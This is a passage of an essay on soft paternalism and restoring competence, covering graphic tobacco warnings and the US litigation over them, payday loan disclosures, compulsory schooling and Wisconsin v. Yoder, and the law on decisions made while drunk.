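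The best evidence on the other side comes from another four-week randomised trial, *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (2015), by Evans, Peters and colleagues. They found that pictures made smokers feel worse about smoking, and that these feelings were associated with closer scrutiny of the warnings and more belief in them. If that is right, fear can support thought, because being upset by a picture gets Lena to read the words next to it.

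More studies measure intentions than behaviour. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments, found that pictures did better than text on 20 of 25 outcomes, such as the intention to quit, but called for research on whether people start or stop smoking. Of the interventions in the later systematic review, nine were randomised and 26 were not. Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, had 100 young waterpipe smokers smoke in two 45-minute sessions, one with a pictorial warning on the device and one without. The warnings reduced their exposure to toxic smoke, but two laboratory sessions are weak evidence of what people do at home.

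On this evidence, picture warnings probably lead some smokers to try to quit. A soft paternalist can defend these warnings as reminders of a danger that smokers tend to put out of their minds, but should be less comfortable with pictures chosen only because they are revolting.

### The American court dispute

American courts have argued about almost the same distinction for more than a decade. In 2009 Congress required cigarette packs to carry nine new text warnings with colour pictures. The warnings were to cover the top half of the front and back of each pack and a fifth of each advertisement. In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose nine pictures and added the number of a helpline for people who wanted to quit. Its stated aim was to reduce smoking.

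Tobacco companies objected that the government was forcing them to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can fairly easily require businesses to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". Other compelled commercial speech must pass a stricter test. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington applied the stricter test to the pictures because it thought their main purpose was to provoke emotion. The court did not find "a shred of evidence" that the pictures would directly reduce smoking, and it struck down the rule (Tushnet 2024, *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings in barest nod to consistency*).

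The FDA then changed its aim. Its new rule, issued in 2020, was meant to improve public understanding of the harms of smoking, and the agency said the purpose was not to get people to quit. The Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, accepted this and held that the new warnings were "both factual and uncontroversial". The judges reasoned that a warning can upset people and still be factual. They compared the pictures with those in a medical textbook and noted that a compulsory statement about bankruptcy can also arouse strong feelings.

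The companies had argued both that the pictures were too emotional and that they would not work. The judges called this inconsistent, since smokers could not both notice the warnings and fail to notice them. Tushnet replies that people can notice a warning without learning from it or changing what they do. She leans towards requiring the government to show that a compulsory disclosure is likely to change the decisions of a noticeable share of consumers. Otherwise, she warns, regulators can tell themselves they have protected people and then blame those who still choose badly.

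Her worry about blame is a good one, but a soft paternalist should judge a warning mainly by whether people understand the risk, rather than by whether they change their decisions. If Lena finally understands the risk and keeps smoking, the warning has succeeded by that standard. The FDA's second aim, public understanding, is therefore easier to justify than its first. Unfortunately, the trials of picture warnings found the least improvement in understanding.

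Courts have since blocked the rule for reasons unrelated to emotion. A Texas district court postponed it, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement on 18 August 2026. Judge Don Willett (2026), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, explained that Congress had listed nine warnings while the FDA was requiring eleven, most of which it had written itself. The ruling was preliminary and found only that the companies would probably win. In 2025, a federal court in Georgia had thrown out the whole rule because the FDA had not disclosed important data when it invited public comment. The government's appeal in that case was still pending in August 2026. As of late 2026, seventeen years after Congress ordered the pictures, American cigarette companies still do not have to print them.

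### The price of a payday loan

Lena's loan poses a different problem, because she may not know what it costs. The US Truth in Lending Act (1968) requires lenders to disclose the terms of consumer credit in a standard form. The Act's stated purpose is to let consumers compare terms and "avoid the uninformed use of credit". It gives some borrowers a few days to cancel, but mostly it leaves borrowers free to take a bad loan once the lender has told them the price.

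A payday loan is a small loan that the borrower repays from her next wages, usually for a flat fee. Suppose Lena borrows $300 for 14 days and the fee is $45. That is 15 per cent of the loan, which may not sound much worse than a credit card. But the card's rate is for a year, and a year contains about 26 periods of 14 days. The annual percentage rate is

(45 ÷ 300) × (365 ÷ 14) ≈ 3.91, or 391 per cent.

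On a credit card charging 20 per cent a year, the same $300 would cost about $2.30 for the fortnight. The annual rate lets Lena see that one loan is nearly twenty times as expensive as the other. If she repays on time, she will pay a $45 fee, not 391 per cent of what she borrowed. If she keeps renewing the loan for a year, she will pay about $1,170 in fees and still owe the original $300.

Even people who are careful with percentages can misjudge the interest rate on an instalment plan. Suppose a shop sells Lena $1,000 of furniture for twelve monthly payments of $100. She pays $200 extra, so she may think the interest rate is 20 per cent. It is about 35 per cent, because she owes the full $1,000 only for the first month and less each month after that.

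Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman studied this mistake in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* (2011), using surveys that asked people a similar question about furniture and recorded the interest on their real loans. Among borrowers whose lenders faced weak enforcement of the Act, people who badly underestimated the rate in the survey tended to pay more for their own loans than people who made smaller mistakes. The difference was much smaller when enforcement was stricter.

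This was not a randomised trial, and borrowers who use different kinds of lender may differ in other ways. But the result suggests that a printed annual rate protects the people who most need it, provided someone makes lenders print it. It doesn't show that these borrowers got better at working out interest. The printed rate may have spared them the calculation or discouraged lenders from overcharging them.

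### What borrowers do with the figures

Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse ran a field experiment with a national chain of payday lenders for *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011). They varied the information on the envelopes in which borrowers received their cash. Some envelopes compared the loan's annual rate with the rates on other kinds of loan. Others showed the total dollar fees for taking up to three months to repay, next to the cost of the same debt on a credit card. A third version showed how many times borrowers typically renewed a loan before paying it off.

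The dollar totals worked best, reducing borrowing over the next four months by about 11 per cent. The annual rates had a weaker and less certain effect. The Act requires lenders to disclose the annual rate, so all the borrowers should already have received it, and they seem to have learned something from the dollar totals that they had not learned from the rate. On a $300 loan with a $45 fee, the totals are $45 after two weeks, $90 after a month, $180 after two months and $270 after three. Lena can compare $270 with her wages much more easily than she can work out what 391 per cent means.

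Bertrand and Morse measured borrowing, not understanding, and a fall in borrowing isn't always good for the borrower. If Lena loses her job because she can't afford to repair the car, she may have been better off with another loan. But the envelope is easier to defend as an aid to competence than a frightening picture. It gave people a true and relevant calculation that many had probably not done, and most went on borrowing.

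James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo, economists at the US Federal Trade Commission, tested borrowers' understanding directly in *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007). They gave 819 recent mortgage customers either the disclosure forms then in use or a simpler prototype, then asked them about the loan. Although participants could look at the form while answering, half of those with the existing forms could not identify the loan amount, about two-thirds did not realise there was a penalty for refinancing early, and nearly nine in ten could not find the total up-front charges. On average, people with the existing forms answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 80 per cent for those with the prototype.

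All of these people had recently taken out a mortgage, and most could presumably understand a clearly presented loan amount. The old forms would have made many of them look less capable than they were. The prototype improved their understanding without teaching them any finance, much as an interpreter may enable a patient to decide about an operation. But the test measured only comprehension, so it doesn't show whether the customers would have chosen better loans.

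### Does mandated disclosure fail?

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should stop relying on it. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to pick the right facts, businesses have to present them clearly, and customers have to notice, read, understand and use them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think at least one of these steps usually fails. Many people read poorly or struggle with numbers, and even capable people dislike studying forms. Each new disclosure also leaves people with less attention for the others.

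Suppose 60 per cent of borrowers notice a disclosure, 60 per cent of those read it, 60 per cent of the readers understand it and 60 per cent of those use it. The disclosure then helps only about 13 borrowers in 100, even though most people who reach each step complete it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms will help much, because a complicated loan remains complicated however it is described. They also think disclosure is popular with lawmakers for bad reasons. It costs the government little and offends few people, so it can take the place of rules that would work better.

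In *TMI?* (2015), a review of the book, Ryan Bubb replies that the evidence is more mixed and that some well-designed disclosures help. Bubb would judge disclosures case by case instead of rejecting the method altogether. The payday envelopes and the mortgage prototype support this view, since both improved on official disclosures by presenting much the same facts differently.

Richard Craswell had already made a different objection in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013). Disclosure can lead sellers to improve their products, whereas critics usually ask whether it helps customers choose among the products on sale. If 13 borrowers in 100 compare rates and walk away from the most expensive lender, that lender may cut its price for everyone. Lena would then get a cheaper loan even if she never read the form.

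Craswell's point is a good defence of disclosure as consumer protection, but it doesn't show that disclosure makes choices more competent, because Lena would understand no more than before. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's strongest evidence concerns long forms that nobody tested on ordinary customers. It supports testing disclosures before making them compulsory, and dropping those that fail, more than it supports abandoning disclosure. It also gives courts a reason not to treat Lena's signature under a page of small print as proof that she understood what she was signing.

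### Boosts and nudges

In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff propose improving people's skills instead, through boosts that build their competence to make their own choices. They contrast boosts with nudges, which Richard Thaler and Sunstein had introduced as ways of presenting options that predictably change behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. Lena's employer nudges her if it enrols her in a pension scheme unless she objects. An example of a boost is teaching her to multiply a flat fee by the number of times she expects to renew a loan.

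Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing nudges from boosts by imagining that the intervention is removed. If people go back to their old behaviour, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost. Once a company stops enrolling people automatically, a new employee who does nothing will save nothing. But Lena can keep doing her multiplication at any lender.

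Labels and disclosures fall somewhere between nudges and boosts. Sunstein classes a cigarette warning or a reminder to pay a bill as an educative nudge, because it gives people information, whereas automatic enrolment is an architectural nudge. He reports that many people find it hard to distinguish boosts from educative nudges. Advocates of boosts answer that they mean improvements in general abilities, not fuel economy labels, although fact boxes, which set out benefits and harms in a short table, can count as boosts. The payday envelope is also a borderline case. It gave the borrower the result of one calculation, but if she learned from it how fees accumulate, she may have been able to use that knowledge elsewhere.

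Boosts have reasonable evidence behind them, at least in finance. *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (Kaiser et al., 2022) pooled 76 randomised experiments covering more than 160,000 participants. On average, financial education improved what people knew and, to a lesser extent, what they did with their money. The evidence for nudges is more disputed. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) re-analysed more than 200 studies and found that the average effect disappeared after correction for journals' preference for positive results. Individual nudges may still work well. Automatic enrolment, for example, has raised participation in pension schemes in many studies.

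An architectural nudge doesn't restore competence, however well it works. Automatic enrolment may give Lena a better pension, and she may be glad of it, but it won't teach her anything about saving. An educative nudge can make her choice better informed and therefore more voluntary, but usually she was already competent to choose and only lacked the information. Of the three, only a boost improves her ability to decide, though it builds competence, as schooling does, rather than restoring it.

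But a boost takes time and requires the learner's cooperation. Lena needs her car on Monday and is unlikely to take a personal finance course before then, so a clear figure on the envelope may be the most anyone can do for her. Unlike a child, she is also legally free to skip the course.

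## Why may children be made to go to school?

Lena's nine-year-old daughter, Ida, would rather spend her days at the stables down the road, but the law requires her to go to school. According to *Special Agents*, a philosophical essay on parents and children, parental authority would count as "a form of paternalistic oppression" if anyone exercised it over adults. Schools have a similar authority. At six hours a day and 190 days a year, ten years of school take up 11,400 hours. Few people would think a government justified in keeping Lena in a classroom for that long to improve her judgement.

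### An ability the child has never had

Adults overrule Ida partly so that she can later decide for herself. School has to develop her competence rather than restore it, and this takes years. Sam could see by breakfast whether sleep had helped Ruth, but Ida's teachers won't be able to identify a particular day when she becomes competent and hand the decision over to her then.

A child has no earlier competent self whose wishes her teachers could follow. They might consider what she will approve of later, but that is an unreliable guide because it may depend on how she spends her childhood. She may be glad to have learned mathematics if she studies it for ten years, but she might be just as glad not to have learned it if she spends those years at the stables.

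But leaving Ida alone would not keep the decision open for her. If she reaches eighteen unable to read, she will have lost much of what she needs to choose a different life and will find it harder to catch up. At nine she can't grasp how much she would be giving up. That is a good reason to overrule her, but it doesn't settle what the school should teach or when it should let her leave.

### Mill's examinations

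Mill thought it almost self-evident that the state should compel the education of every citizen up to a certain standard. In *On Liberty*, he complains that people treat a man's children as if they were literally part of him, and so think his freedom includes leaving them ignorant. Mill calls having a child without a fair prospect of feeding and educating it "a moral crime" against the child and society. Compelling the father to educate his child therefore falls under the harm principle. The compulsion is paternalistic only toward the child, and Mill had already excluded children from his rule against paternalism.

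Under his scheme, an examiner would check at a fixed age whether Ida could read. If she couldn't, and her father had no good excuse, he would have to pay for her schooling and a moderate fine, which he would work off if necessary. She would take an examination on more subjects each year until she had a minimum of general knowledge. Anything beyond that would be voluntary.

Mill wanted the state to help poor families with fees but not to run most of the schools. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He would also limit the examinations to facts. On religion, an examiner could ask Ida what a church teaches and on what grounds, but not whether the teaching is true.

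These limits partly make up for the lack of an earlier self to consult. Nobody knows what Ida will value at thirty, so the state should insist on things that will be useful to her whatever she values. But a child whose home punished every doubt could still pass Mill's examinations, because she could learn what other churches teach without ever being free to consider joining one.

### The right to an open future

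In "Children, Paternalism, and Education" (1980), the political theorist Amy Gutmann, like Mill, wants a standard that doesn't presuppose one view of the good life. She adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things people have reason to want whatever else they want. She argues that a child's primary goods include an education that prepares her to choose among the ways of life her society offers. The child's later gratitude can't be the test of whether the schooling was justified, because successful indoctrination would produce it too.

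Feinberg reached a similar view the same year in "The Child's Right to an Open Future". He points out that people can violate some of a child's rights before she is able to use them. A baby can't walk, but anyone who cripples her has already taken away her freedom to walk later. Feinberg calls these "rights-in-trust", because adults must keep them safe until the child grows up. An education that fits a child for only one way of life also violates these rights, by closing off the others before she can choose. He also answers the worry that upbringing creates the self it is supposed to serve. Children show talents and temperaments of their own very early, so parents can follow these and give the child a growing share in the decisions.

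Keeping as many options open as possible can't be the right aim, though. Hours of violin practice leave fewer for swimming, and if Ida could become a champion rider only by training all day from the age of nine, school closes that option. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that this supposed right adds nothing, because any justified claim made in its name can rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. This seems correct, and it barely weakens the case for schooling. Ida has a strong interest in becoming able to judge the life her parents offer her. That interest can justify reading lessons without implying that Lena wrongs her by not buying a violin.

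### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The best-known test of these arguments is the case of three fathers in Wisconsin, two Old Order Amish and one conservative Amish Mennonite. State law required children to attend school until sixteen. Teaching American History's edited opinion in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* records that the men kept their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, out of school after the eighth grade.

In 1972 the Supreme Court sided with the fathers. As the National Constitution Center explains, the Court held that their religious freedom outweighed the state's interest in further schooling, because the high school curriculum was "in sharp conflict" with Amish values. The judges were also impressed by the practical training Amish teenagers received at home, and doubted that another year or two of high school would do much more to make them self-supporting citizens.

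Gutmann's argument counts against the exemption. Training on an Amish farm prepares a teenager well for an Amish life but much less well for any other, and religious freedom entitles parents to live by their own faith, not to decide their children's. Feinberg's principle also counts against the exemption, although missing two years of school makes less difference than missing eight would.

The political theorist Shelley Burtt defends the parents in "The Proper Scope of Parental Authority" (2003), where she argues that we don't owe children an open future. She thinks parents owe their children what they need to develop, including affection, moral guidance and the ability to reason, and that parents who provide this may raise a child within one demanding tradition. Burtt also denies that such an upbringing must produce people who can't think for themselves. A religious education can teach a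 child to examine her conduct and to resist buying or watching what everyone around her does, which an ordinary high school may not do.

Burtt is right that a child can learn to reason inside a tradition, and that secular children also inherit most of their values. But Ida also needs to be able to reason about the tradition itself. An Amish girl who can read well, knows something of how other people live and could support herself elsewhere may have enough education to stay or leave by her own choice. If she lacks any of these, her parents have not met her needs, however devoted they are. By this standard, the exemption was a close case, and it would have been much harder to defend if the children had left school after the fourth grade.

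The Court paid little attention to what the children wanted, and Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part on this ground. One of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own beliefs were against high school, but nobody had asked the other two. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, treats the case as the test of Feinberg's right to an open future and as an example of what happens when a fifteen-year-old has no say in her education. If Barbara Miller, one of the two who weren't asked, had wanted to go to high school, the exemption would have replaced the state's compulsion with her father's, leaving her with less schooling and no more choice.

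### Does school make better decision-makers?

All these arguments assume that school improves children's ability to choose. To test this, researchers need to measure how well people decide without judging what they choose. Economists do this by checking whether a person's choices contradict each other.

Suppose a student has $12 to spend on red and blue tokens, and a coin toss will decide which colour pays out. In one round, red tokens cost $2 and blue tokens cost $1, and she buys 5 red and 2 blue. In the next round the prices swap, and she buys 2 red and 5 blue. Each time she spends the full $12 when she could have bought the other selection for $9, so she has treated each selection as better than the other. One common score for consistency is the fraction to which her budgets would have to shrink for this contradiction to disappear, which here is 9/12, or 0.75. As *Does Anxiety Improve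 Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains, a perfect score of 1 means that all the choices fit a single stable set of preferences.

Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and colleagues used tests of this kind in a randomised trial in Malawi, published in *Science* in 2018. The research network J-PAL describes the trial in *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*. In 2012 the researchers paid one year's school fees and a small stipend, about $70 in all, for girls in randomly chosen classrooms. Four years later they asked 2,812 girls from the trial, including some who had not received the support, to divide money between risky options and between earlier and later dates.

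Girls who received the money in ninth grade made more consistent choices than the comparison group, by 3.3 percentage points in tasks about risk and 3.1 in tasks about time. They had also dropped out less and passed more exams. Girls who received it in tenth grade did not improve in either schooling or decision-making. This suggests that schooling caused the improvement, though the cash may have helped in other ways. The gain was small, and the trial removed a financial barrier rather than forcing anyone to attend.

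A study of actual compulsion was less encouraging. In 1972 England raised the school-leaving age from fifteen to sixteen for everyone born after 1 September 1957. For *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce (2019) surveyed 2,700 people born within three years of that date and had each make 25 choices involving risk, with real money at stake. The reform had improved their qualifications and affected their incomes, but the researchers found no effect on their decisions or the quality of those decisions. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* reports another null result for the same reform, although brain scans are a poor substitute for observing people's choices.

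Newer evidence is mixed. Entorf and Dohmen (2025), in *The Effect of Compulsory Education on Non-Cognitive Skills*, compared people born shortly before and after the cut-off dates for five schooling reforms in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana and Vietnam. Those affected by the reforms were more likely to say that they considered alternatives and consequences before deciding. But they reported less perseverance, and fewer of them preferred $1,800 in a year to $1,200 today. The first result relies on self-reports. Preferring the money today may not be a failing, since someone with a leaking roof has a good reason to take it. Earlier studies of schooling and patience also found conflicting results.

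Consistency is only part of competence, the part closest to reasoning. A student could score 1 without understanding a loan agreement or appreciating that its penalties apply to her. None of these researchers compared ordinary pupils with children who had never gone to school, and they mostly measured the value of a little more schooling. The case for the early years hardly depends on such experiments, because a woman who can't read can't check what she is signing. The case for forcing a sixteenth year on someone is much weaker if its purpose is competence. Higher earnings are a real benefit, but a soft paternalist can't use them to justify keeping a teenager in school against her will if she already understands what she is turning down.

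### Ida at fifteen

Suppose Ida, now fifteen, wants to leave school and train with a farrier. She reads well, has worked for him every Saturday for two years and knows she may regret giving up her examinations. Grill's doubts about coercing capable teenagers apply to her.

Research on medical consent suggests that age alone is a poor reason to dismiss a child's wishes. In *Why children's research assent matters*, Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues (2026) report that children as young as twelve often have cognitive capacities for informed consent comparable to those of adults. They discuss a child with cancer who refuses to join a study meant to protect her mental abilities, and argue that the better she understands the choice, the stronger the reasons to respect her refusal.

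But competence is specific to a decision, so Ida's ability to consent to a medical trial would not prove that she can judge whether to leave school, a choice with consequences over forty years. Her parents and teachers would have to ask her about the farrier, the wages and what she would do if she hurt her back. If she can answer sensibly, their remaining objection is that they would choose differently. If she can't, she should still have a say in what and where she studies. In *Welfare paternalism and the paradox of protection*, Ó Néill (2026) makes a similar point about children whom the authorities confine for their safety. He accepts that paternalism may promote a child's later autonomy, but wants the authorities to act proportionately and take the child's wishes seriously.

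Compulsion for the sake of competence should therefore end when a young person has the basic skills she needs for adult life and can understand and weigh the decision to leave. A right to return later for free would make that decision easier to reverse, so Feinberg's variable standard would require somewhat less voluntariness.

Finland extended compulsory schooling to eighteen in 2021. In *Compulsory Schooling in the 21st Century*, Junttila (2025) associates the reform with a 20 per cent fall in dropout among students between fifteen and eighteen, followed by a sharp but temporary rise once the law no longer applied to them. Students in the first cohorts were 1.5 percentage points more likely to finish secondary school by age twenty. The law therefore seems to have helped some students gain a qualification, while others only dropped out later.

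A government might also keep teenagers in education to prevent crime, which would be a harm-principle argument. England's later extension of the participation age gives this argument little support. *The effect of education participation on youth custody* found that the law raised participation at seventeen by 1.7 percentage points for boys and 1.2 for girls but did not affect their chance of being in custody.

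### Why the law uses a fixed age

Almost no law makes leaving school depend on whether a particular fifteen-year-old is ready. Suber observes that lawmakers who choose a fixed age know they will misjudge some people, and that this is unjust to those people. The alternative is to interview everyone, which is expensive and may not identify competence reliably either.

Suppose that 20,000 of a country's 100,000 fifteen-year-olds are competent to decide about leaving school. A leaving age of sixteen wrongly keeps all 20,000 in school for up to a year. If examiners interviewed everyone and were wrong one time in ten, they would wrongly keep only 2,000 in school but would wrongly release 8,000 of the other 80,000. That is half as many mistakes, but some of the 8,000 might never return to school, whereas those wrongly kept in school by the age rule can leave at sixteen. These numbers are invented,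 and an error rate of one in ten may be optimistic, since experienced doctors agreed so poorly about whether patients with mild Alzheimer's disease were competent.

These reasons of convenience and caution don't show that a birthday changes what Ida can do. *Origins and Departures*, a work on childhood in liberal thought, argues that age matters not only as a sign of reason but also because educational paternalism comes at the beginning of a life. This would help explain why nobody may send Lena back to school even if she knows less mathematics than her daughter. Lena has a job, debts and plans that compulsory lessons would disrupt, while Ida is still forming her plans. But this difference is smaller at fifteen than at nine, and smaller still because Ida already has a plan.

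A fixed age is easier to defend if it allows exceptions. The law could presume that fifteen-year-olds should stay in school, and assess only those who ask to leave. That would cost far less than interviewing everyone, and would give Ida a chance to show that the presumption is wrong in her case. The examiners would have to interview her without her parents, since a family that wanted her wages could otherwise make the request for her.

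## When may friends hold someone back until they are sober?

Martin's friends need to wait only a night for him to become competent again, while Ida's teachers may need ten years to make her competent to run her own life. The body clears alcohol at roughly 0.015 percentage points an hour, so if Martin's blood alcohol is 0.20 per cent at midnight, it will be about 0.08 per cent at eight and close to zero by one in the afternoon. He will wake up with the same daughter, job and plans, and can then judge what his friends did. Sobering someone up is therefore the clearest case of restoring competence, and it usually meets the conditions for restoration more easily than taking Ruth's manuscript did. But his friends still need a reason to hold him, and his being drunk doesn't always give them one.

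### Two weddings

Suppose Martin is drunk. He met Carla at nine in the evening, proposed at eleven and wants to be at an all-night chapel by one. He has never made a sober decision to marry her. If his friends hold him back until noon the next day, they don't override any decision he made while competent, and he can propose again once he is sober.

His brother Daniel has been engaged for a year. He has booked the hall and argued with his fiancée about money and children. On the morning of the wedding he drinks half a bottle of whisky to calm his nerves, and he arrives as drunk as Martin. But Daniel decided to marry when he was competent, and he is only carrying out that decision. Anyone who stopped the wedding because he was drunk would frustrate a plan he made while sober.

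His friends might still ask the registrar to delay the ceremony a few hours, so that he can say his vows clearly and nobody can question the marriage later. That would help him do what he had planned. If they suspect that he drank because he has doubts, they have good reason to take him outside and ask. If he says he is only dreading the speech, they have no reason to call off the wedding.

The case would be harder if drunk Daniel announced that he no longer wanted to marry and asked for a taxi to the airport. His plans from last year would not entitle his friends to force him to marry. That would be a much greater wrong than a delay, and he may be saying something he was afraid to say sober. But they could keep his phone until the evening, so that he doesn't end the engagement by text before he can think about it.

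Delay can also do harm. If Carla is emigrating at dawn, holding Martin until noon may end the romance. That seems bearable if they met only four hours ago, particularly as he can follow her. If they had been together for ten years and he had often talked of marrying her, his friends would need to be much surer that his decision was due to the whisky.

### Drunk people who can still decide

Ambulance crews have to judge the capacity of drinkers they have never met. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting* warns that a patient who has been drinking may still have capacity, and that no laboratory value can determine whether he does. Someone with a high tolerance may be able to decide despite a high blood alcohol level, while a chronic drinker may be worse off at a low level because withdrawal can cause delirium. Waiting for such a patient to sober up could make him less competent,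 so he needs medical care more than confinement.

The same guidance recommends restraining patients who lack capacity and those "whose capacity is in question". The second group could include almost anyone who appears to have been drinking. A soft paternalist can accept briefly restraining a man with a head injury to find out whether he understands that he may be bleeding into his brain, but should not accept the same treatment for a man with a grazed knee.

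It is also hard to tell who is drunk. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a Finnish study from 1977 in which emergency doctors recognised intoxication in only 28 per cent of patients with a blood alcohol level of 0.06 to 0.10 per cent, and in 54 per cent of those with a level of 0.11 to 0.15 per cent. Overall, they missed half of the intoxicated patients. Recognising intoxication is a different task from judging competence, and many of the patients whom the doctors took for sober may have been able to decide about their treatment. But if trained staff often can't tell that someone is drunk, Martin's friends shouldn't rely on his breath or his walk, especially if they have been drinking too. They would learn more by asking him what he is about to sign and how he would get out of it.

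Medical researchers have handled consent from drunk patients in two ways. *Evaluation of alcohol intoxication on primary and secondary haemostasis*, a study of blood clotting by researchers in Düsseldorf, required blood from people who were still severely drunk. The researchers asked the 21 patients or their relatives for preliminary consent, asked the patients again the next day when they were sober, and promised to delete the results of anyone who refused. *Effectiveness of a brief intervention and text-based booster in the emergency department* describes how researchers in Moshi, Tanzania, tested a programme to reduce harmful drinking. They could wait, so clinicians repeatedly reassessed patients who arrived drunk, and the researchers enrolled people only once they were sober and could consent.

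The Moshi method is safer for the patient, because a sober refusal in Düsseldorf couldn't undo the blood draw. But asking again the next day works well for things people can undo, and courts treat many drunken bargains similarly.

### Contracts signed while drunk

Section 16 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of contract law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute, gives the usual American rule. A drunk person's contract is voidable, meaning that the person may later cancel it or keep it, if the other party has reason to know that the person is too drunk to reasonably understand the deal and its consequences or to act reasonably in relation to it.

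In *Incapacity Defenses*, the law professor Jennifer Martin gives two examples. Esther, who is stumbling and slurring her words, buys a used car for $7,500 and can probably cancel, because the dealer could see her condition. Ingrid is just as drunk but shows no sign of it when she orders a life-size cardboard cutout of Elvis. That afternoon she remembers nothing, but she still has to pay. Ingrid may have been no more competent than Esther, but the rule holds her to the bargain to protect the seller, who had no reason to suspect she was drunk.

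Someone who wants to cancel an agreement made while drunk must act soon after sobering up. In October 1981 a South Dakota farmer, Mervin Hyland, was drunk when he signed a promissory note that made him liable for $9,800 his son owed a bank. He later said he had no memory of it. The trial judge found that he had been "entirely without understanding" and that the note was void. The Supreme Court of South Dakota reversed this decision in *First State Bank of Sinai v. Hyland* (1987). Hyland had bought cattle, hauled grain and written cheques that autumn, and the judges noted that forgetting a transaction does not prove that a person failed to understand it at the time.

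They decided that the note was only voidable and that Hyland had lost his right to cancel it. When he learned the following spring that the note was overdue, he paid almost $900 in interest. By the time he objected, his son had gone bankrupt and the bank had lost its chance to collect from the son.

The court's evidence that Hyland was competent is weak. Buying cattle on 1 October doesn't show what he understood in his kitchen nearly three weeks later, and only his son was there. The argument from his later conduct is much better. Once he was sober and knew about the note, he could have refused it, but he paid. An older treatise, *Lunatics Drunkards And Spendthrifts Part 13*, likewise says that a man who keeps when sober what he bought when drunk has accepted the bargain.

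Courts don't release people from contracts just because they had been drinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man, Zehmer, agreed over drinks to sell his farm for $50,000 and wrote the contract on a restaurant bill. He testified that he had been "high as a Georgia pine", according to the opinion reprinted in KU Law's *ASW Reading for Mock Class 2025*. The court enforced the sale. Zehmer had been clear-headed enough to rewrite the contract so that his wife could sign it too.

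The standard of proof can also be high. An Italian businessman signed for $1 million of credit at a Las Vegas casino and later said that he was drunk at the time. With interest and costs, the debt grew to more than $2.6 million, according to National Law Review's *drinking may have dethroned his reason and his gaming debt*. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Nevada acknowledged that anyone who relies on his own voluntary drunkenness faces a "very high burden", but it ordered a new trial because the trial judge had refused to hear any evidence of the businessman's drinking.

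Martin's friends have little reason to use force tonight to stop a bargain that he can cancel tomorrow. They can let him buy a cardboard Elvis. But if he wants to sell his house to a stranger who can't tell that he is drunk, they have a better reason to take the pen from him, because he may have to fight the sale in court.

### Enlistment and marriage

Joining the army and getting married are harder to undo. The US Supreme Court compared the two in *In re Grimley* (1890), because each is a contract that gives a person a new status. American law therefore tries to prevent drunken enlistment by barring every branch of the armed forces from enlisting anyone who is intoxicated (10 U.S.C. § 504). The secretaries in charge may make exceptions for deserters and people with felony convictions, but not for intoxicated people. A recruit enlisted in breach of this rule still comes under military law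 after staying voluntarily once competent, drawing military pay and performing military duties.

Under Britain's eighteenth-century Mutiny Acts, a recruit had to go before a magistrate between 24 hours and four days after enlisting. He could withdraw if he returned the enlistment money and paid another 20 shillings, known as smart money. The delay gave him time to sober up, but 20 shillings was a month's pay for a private earning eightpence a day. A recruit who had spent his enlistment money on drink and could not borrow enough to withdraw might have to serve anyway. The Army Act of 1881 gave recruits three months to buy their discharge, but it could cost as much as £10.

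Marriage law relies more on undoing the mistake. In Texas, a court may annul a marriage if the petitioner was too drunk to consent and has not voluntarily lived with the other spouse since sobering up. In England and Wales, a spouse usually has three years to seek annulment of a marriage that lacked valid consent, but may lose that right by leading the other spouse to think that he accepts the marriage.

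These rules require consent at the ceremony, so even Daniel might be able to annul his wedding if he was too drunk to give it. His year of planning doesn't count as consent in advance, because an engaged man is free to change his mind until he has made his vows. But his friends know from the planning that he wants to marry, so they should try to postpone the ceremony rather than prevent it.

### Cooling-off periods

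Texas also has a rule that makes it less necessary for friends to step in. Couples must normally wait 72 hours between getting a marriage licence and holding the ceremony. This would stop Martin from marrying tonight without delaying Daniel, who could have collected his licence weeks ago, and nobody would have to judge how drunk either brother is.

Other cooling-off periods come after the signature. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, someone who borrows against the home she lives in can usually cancel until midnight on the third business day after she signs and receives the required disclosures and notice of her right to cancel. If she signs on a Friday, she normally has until midnight on Tuesday, because Saturday counts as a business day here and Sunday does not. The lender may not pay out the money in the meantime, and if she cancels, she owes no interest or fees. The right can last up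 to three years if the lender never gives her the papers, but it doesn't cover a loan to buy the home.

This restricts the borrower a little, since she can't have the money on Friday even if she is sure she wants it. She can waive the waiting period in a genuine financial emergency, such as a burst pipe flooding the house. For everyone else, protection against losing a home because of a decision made on one bad evening is worth a delay of only three days.

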